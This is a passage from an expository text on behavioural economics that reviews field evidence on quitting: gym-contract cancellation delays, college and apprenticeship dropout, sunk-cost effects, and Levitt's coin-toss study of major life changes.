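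## What field evidence says about giving up

Gyms, colleges and employers have records of who quit and when. In a few cases, researchers also know what people expected when they began, which helps to distinguish bad luck from mistakes.

### Paying for a gym and not going

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could buy ten visits for $100 or a monthly membership, usually $70 to $85, that renewed until they cancelled. They could also pay ten monthly fees upfront for a year's membership that did not renew automatically.

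Members who paid the full monthly fee went to the gym 4.4 times a month in their first half-year. They paid about $17 a visit, and 80 per cent of them would have saved money with the ten-visit pass. Over a whole membership, members lost an average of $614 out of $1,423 spent. A fee of $75 makes sense for someone who goes at least eight times a month. Illness or a job change may make one member go less, but such bad luck should average out over the 866 people in the sample.

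People seem to expect to go to the gym far more often than they do. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall how often they would go the next month, and the average answer was 9.5 times. Members of the New England clubs went 4.2 times a month. The comparison is rough because the people in the mall were not members of those clubs. When the researchers asked the same 48 people to imagine going five times a month, 30 chose the ten-visit pass over a $70 monthly fee.

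A person who knows about her own present bias might still choose the monthly fee, because it makes each visit free and so helps her to go. This could explain the high price per visit, but not why members kept paying after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of the contract, which cost members $187 in fees. One in five let at least four months pass.

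DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long a consistent member would wait to cancel, assuming that the trouble of cancelling varies from day to day and that on one day in five the member would pay at most $10 to avoid it.

1. A member who has stopped going loses $70/30, or $2.33, for each day she delays.
2. If she is willing to cancel when the trouble is worth $10, she gets such a day at least one day in five, so she waits four days on average at most.
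3. If she isn't, she must expect to gain by waiting. She can save at most $10, and she loses $2.33 a day, so she expects to wait no more than 4.3 days.

| Member | Average delay if she never goes | Average delay if she goes four times a month |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | At most 4.3 days | At most 10 days |
| Sophisticated, β 0.8 | At most about 5 days | At most 12.5 days |
| Naive, β 0.7 | Not calculated | Over 60 days |

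The clubs' billing rules explain some of the delay. Anyone who cancelled after the 10th of the month had to pay for the next month too, so a member who made her last visit on 20 March and cancelled the next day would show a delay of one full month. The rule accounts for at most one of the 2.31 months. Some members may have meant to go back and only gradually learned that they wouldn't. But DellaVigna and Malmendier counted only people who had paid no joining fee, so leaving and rejoining later would have cost them little.

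Heidhues and Strack's theorem suggests that a time-consistent member could wait this long if the burden of cancelling varied oddly enough from day to day. But to wait sixty days on average while losing $2.33 a day, she would have to find cancelling on an ordinary day worse than losing about $140, which is a lot for writing a letter.

The naive model can explain the delay without such costs, because cancelling resembles posting Akerlof's box. If cancelling always felt like losing $15, and each day's delay lost a naive member $1, she would put it off forever with any β below 15/16, or about 0.94. DellaVigna and Malmendier let the cost of cancelling vary by about $2 around $15. A naive member with a β of 0.7 then delays for over 60 days on average and has a one in five chance of delaying for over 120 days, which are close to the real figures. If the cost varies much more than this, a day when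 cancelling is easy comes sooner and the naive model no longer fits, so the β of 0.7 depends on the spread they assumed.

Leaving took no effort under the annual contract, and about 40 per cent of annual members were still enrolled in the fifteenth month. Monthly members, who had paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17 per cent more likely to still be enrolled. Annual members who stayed for a second year went 6.0 times a month, compared with 4.4 for all annual members in the first year, because people who rarely went had dropped out. Among monthly members, attendance fell in the second half-year.

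DellaVigna and Malmendier considered several other explanations. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain the choice of contract, because 89 per cent of members started with one that renews itself, which forgetful people should avoid. Pressure from sales staff does not seem to explain it either, because members of one health insurance plan, which had told them about both options, still paid $10.31 a visit when they could have paid $6. Members who paid more per visit tended to take longer to cancel, with a correlation of about 0.19, which suggests that both mistakes have the same cause.

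The gym records all fit members who overestimate either their future self-control or how efficiently they will get such things done. DellaVigna and Malmendier say that the second would lead to the same predictions without any self-control problem. The records can rule out members with consistent preferences and correct expectations, however much trouble cancelling could plausibly be, but they can't separate naive present bias from optimism about time and energy.

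### Why students leave college

Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2012), in *Learning about academic ability and the college drop-out decision*, surveyed the 2001 entrants to Berea College in Kentucky just before their first classes and then ten to twelve times a year. The college admits students from low-income families and charges no tuition, and forty per cent of its students do not graduate. The researchers asked students to estimate the chance that their average grade would fall in each of several ranges, to track how their beliefs changed as grades came in.

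The students were too optimistic at first and then lowered their expectations considerably. Using the 268 students who answered surveys throughout the first year, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner estimate that dropout between the first and second years would have been 41 per cent lower if students had learned nothing about their grades and ability.

This partly supports Manski's account of enrolment as an experiment. Entrants put their chance of graduating at 86 per cent on average, so if their expectations had been correct, about 14 per cent would have dropped out, not 40. Much of what students learned was that they had been too optimistic from the start. The 41 per cent covers both ordinary news and the correction of this mistake, because the simulation keeps students at their original beliefs.

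A student with naive present bias expects to study more than she will. At Berea, however, students were too optimistic about their grades mostly because they overestimated their ability, and much less because they overestimated how long they would study. This counts against naive present bias as the main source of their disappointment, but the researchers did not measure β, and the finding does not explain why the other 59 per cent dropped out.

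Students can also get news about money. Vardishvili (2024) built a model of the American economy in which students don't know from year to year how large their grants will be. In the model, this uncertainty alone causes a third of college dropout, and it mostly affects able students from poor families. This share can't be added to Berea's 41 per cent, because Berea's free tuition removes much of this uncertainty and the two estimates describe different students.

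### Measuring present bias before students quit

Backes-Gellner, Herz and colleagues (2018), in *Do Preferences and Biases Predict Life Outcomes?*, used choices with real stakes to measure present bias (β) and long-run patience in 265 Swiss apprentices at the start of their training, 30 of whom later dropped out. Apprentices with more present bias were slightly more likely to drop out, but the link was not statistically significant. Patience mattered more, as apprentices who were one standard deviation more patient were about 2.6 percentage points less likely to drop out, against an average rate of 11.5 per cent.

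Backes-Gellner and colleagues explain this with the beta-delta formula. If training costs c now and brings b in every later period, an apprentice enrols when δ/(1 − δ) is above c/b. Once training has begun, she stays when βδ/(1 − δ) is above c/b. Bad news raises c/b. A small change in δ moves βδ/(1 − δ) much more than an equal change in β. With a δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.8, the expression equals 15.2. Raising δ by 0.01 increases it to 19.2, while raising β by 0.01 increases it only to 15.4. If news drives dropout, patience (δ) should therefore predict who leaves.

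The study had only thirty dropouts, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of present bias on dropping out. About a month before training ended, 42 of the 181 apprentices who answered a survey had neither a job nor a plan for further study. A β one standard deviation lower predicted a 13 to 18 percentage point higher chance of having no job, relative to having one. Among these apprentices, present bias was therefore linked much more clearly to delay in looking for work than to abandoning the training.

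Other evidence points towards present bias. Cadena and Keys (2015), as Backes-Gellner and colleagues report, found that young Americans whom an interviewer had described as restless and impatient were more likely to drop out of college. The link was strongest for those who left after the third year, when students should have little left to learn about themselves. However, an interviewer's impression can't separate present bias from ordinary impatience, and it may also reflect ability. In *Time Preferences, Study Effort, and Academic Performance*, first-year students who preferred immediate payments got lower grades and failed more exams, but electronic records showed no significant difference in how much they studied.

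Kemptner and Tolan (2016), in *The Role of Time Preferences in Educational Decision Making*, estimated a full model of schooling choices from German survey data, using reforms that changed how long a degree takes. They found time-inconsistent behaviour, and that larger grants and student loans had substantially different effects in their model than in one with exponential discounting. Like the estimates from tax returns, these results depend on the model's other assumptions being right, including those about what students know.

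Present bias and mistaken beliefs may not be separate causes. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked students on a large university course how much they expected to benefit from studying. The average answer rose by about 20 per cent as the exam approached and fell by about as much afterwards. The researchers compared students with different exam dates to allow for news that reached everyone. They argue that people with present bias exaggerate the value of work to themselves when they most need the motivation to do it. If so, a student's optimism about a course may help her stay on it.

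In *Identifying a Cumulative Learning Technology*, Shaikh (2025) followed nearly 3,700 students on an online introductory programming course at a Canadian university. In any week, 15 to 20 per cent spent no time on the homework. An extra reminder led students to spend an average of 23 more minutes on it, and reminders helped inattentive students most, so forgetting accounts for some of the missed work. Shaikh estimated from survey answers that 68 per cent of students were myopic, meaning that they ignored how learning the basics makes later study more productive. This is different from present bias (β below 1). The study concerns effort rather than dropout.

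High non-completion rates online can also overstate how many people give up. *From Early Participation to Later Completion* (2026) compared two groups of 438 people on a self-paced programme. Of those who earned no points in the first week, 4.8 per cent went on to complete a course, compared with 47.7 per cent of those who did earn points. But of the 417 people in the first group who completed nothing, 373 had never enrolled in a self-paced course. They had therefore not abandoned one, and the limit on how many consistent people can start and then quit doesn't apply to them.

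### Going on because of what one has spent

People can also make the opposite mistake and continue a project because they have already paid for it. In Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), people buying season tickets at a college theatre were randomly assigned one of three prices. Those who paid full price went to more plays than those who got a discount. The tickets were the same, so the price should not have affected how often people went.

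The experiment doesn't show which group was making the mistake. The full-price customers may have gone to plays they didn't want to see, or the discount customers may have skipped plays they would have been glad to have seen, as gym members skip workouts. Someone who often stays home and regrets it might benefit from having paid more.

Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start new plants quickly, since no one would stop them with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". They call this reasoning irrational, because past costs are irrelevant to current decisions. But the executive's prediction could be right even if people ignore past costs, because finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one. Detecting a sunk-cost effect requires varying the past cost while keeping the remaining cost the same, as the theatre experiment did.

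Researchers have had difficulty establishing the sunk cost effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) call it "elusive" in the full title of their experimental paper, *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*. *Mnemonomics* (2011) traces the effect to limited memory. In its experiment, participants were more inclined to continue after a high initial cost when the design limited what they could remember. Otherwise, they were less inclined to continue after a high initial cost.

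Forgetting can make past effort informative. Suppose a woman started a project when finishing it would take 4 more units of effort. She knew the reward then, but now remembers only that rewards of this kind are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. She then learns that finishing will take 15 units.

- If starting took 2, she would have begun only for a reward of at least 6, so she now expects 13 on average and stops.
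- If starting took 10, she would have begun only for a reward of at least 14, so she now expects 17 and goes on.

A person with consistent preferences may still continue a task because she has already spent more on it. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people are often right to take sunk costs into account, because these carry information, affect their reputation, or leave them with less time and money. A builder who walks away from half-finished houses will lose customers. A novelist who has spent ten years on one book has ten fewer years in which to write another. Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, adds that the convincing cases of the sunk cost fallacy usually involve organisations and probably have non-psychological causes, such as competition.

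These reasons don't easily explain the theatre result. Customers got the discount at random, so it held no information about the plays. Those who paid full price had less money left for other evenings out, but a ticket discount is a small part of most people's budgets.

### When the two biases meet

Reluctance to waste past effort can cancel out present bias. The woman on the evening course has fifty hours of work left, and the certificate feels worth 49. If quitting also feels like losing more than a tenth of the ten hours she has already worked, she finishes. She ends up ten hours ahead, whereas quitting would have left her ten hours behind.

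The same feeling harms people who have a good reason to stop, like the owner of the motorbike when the repair costs more than the bike will be worth. On longer projects, the feeling grows stronger as the amount already spent increases.

*Planning with Multiple Biases* models present bias and sunk-cost bias together, and *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021) extends the work on sunk costs to projects in which chance partly determines what happens after each step. The later paper leaves open whether fan-shaped projects like Akerlof's are the worst case for people who know they have sunk-cost bias.

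### Quitting on the toss of a coin

People who quit a job or a relationship may be happier than those who stayed, but that may be because they were happier to begin with or had worse jobs. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) avoided this problem by letting chance influence the choice. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), he invited undecided people to toss a virtual coin on his website for decisions ranging from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour.

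Participants did not have to follow the coin toss, but for important decisions, those assigned to make a change were more likely to do so than those assigned to carry on as before. They were also more satisfied with their decision, and happier six months later. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were alike at the start, so any later difference must come from the toss. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second make a change, and the first group is 0.4 points happier on average. If the toss affects happiness only through the change, the 20 per cent of people it swayed gained an average of 2 points.

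A person in real doubt should see her two options as about equally good. If she is judging them correctly, it should make little difference which one the coin pushes her toward. But people gained by changing, so they had probably needed too strong a reason to change. Levitt suggests in the 2016 version that people "may be excessively cautious when facing life-changing choices".

The result applies to people who were already torn and were willing to consult a coin on a website. It doesn't show whether people who left a job without hesitating left too soon. Participants knew how the coin had landed, and someone who has just made a big change may want to believe it was right. Six months may be too short to judge the effects of leaving a career. Not every change means abandoning a project, and the experiment can't show whether people had stayed because of fear of the unknown, sunk costs or present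 bias.

### Too early or too late

Present bias makes people avoid whatever is unpleasant now, so it can delay quitting as well as hasten it. Resigning involves an awkward conversation today and brings a better job later, so a naive person may keep planning to resign for years.

| Decision | Unpleasant now | Present bias predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a course | The work | Quitting too early | Weak link among Swiss apprentices; at Berea, much dropout followed from learning |
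| Redeeming pawned gold | The repayment | Giving up too early | Required instalments cut defaults by about a sixth |
| Cancelling an unused gym contract | The letter or visit | Quitting too late | Over two months' delay on average |
| Leaving a job or relationship | The upheaval | Quitting too late | People in doubt were happier after a change |

These studies don't support a single conclusion about people in general. The clearest mistakes are cancelling contracts too late and making major changes too late, after long doubt. Participants in the token-waiting experiments also held on about twice as long as they should have, although stopping required nothing unpleasant. Even at Berea, where dropout looks like the problem, some students may have stayed too long. Those with the worst grades lowered their expectations sharply but remained too optimistic, because they attributed too much of their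 poor performance to temporary causes.

Quitting too early is harder to detect because nobody sees what the person would have gained by finishing. The best evidence comes from the pawnshop experiment, because the lender imposed instalments on some customers. An equivalent test for college would have to make some students stay who wanted to leave, including some who would be better off leaving.
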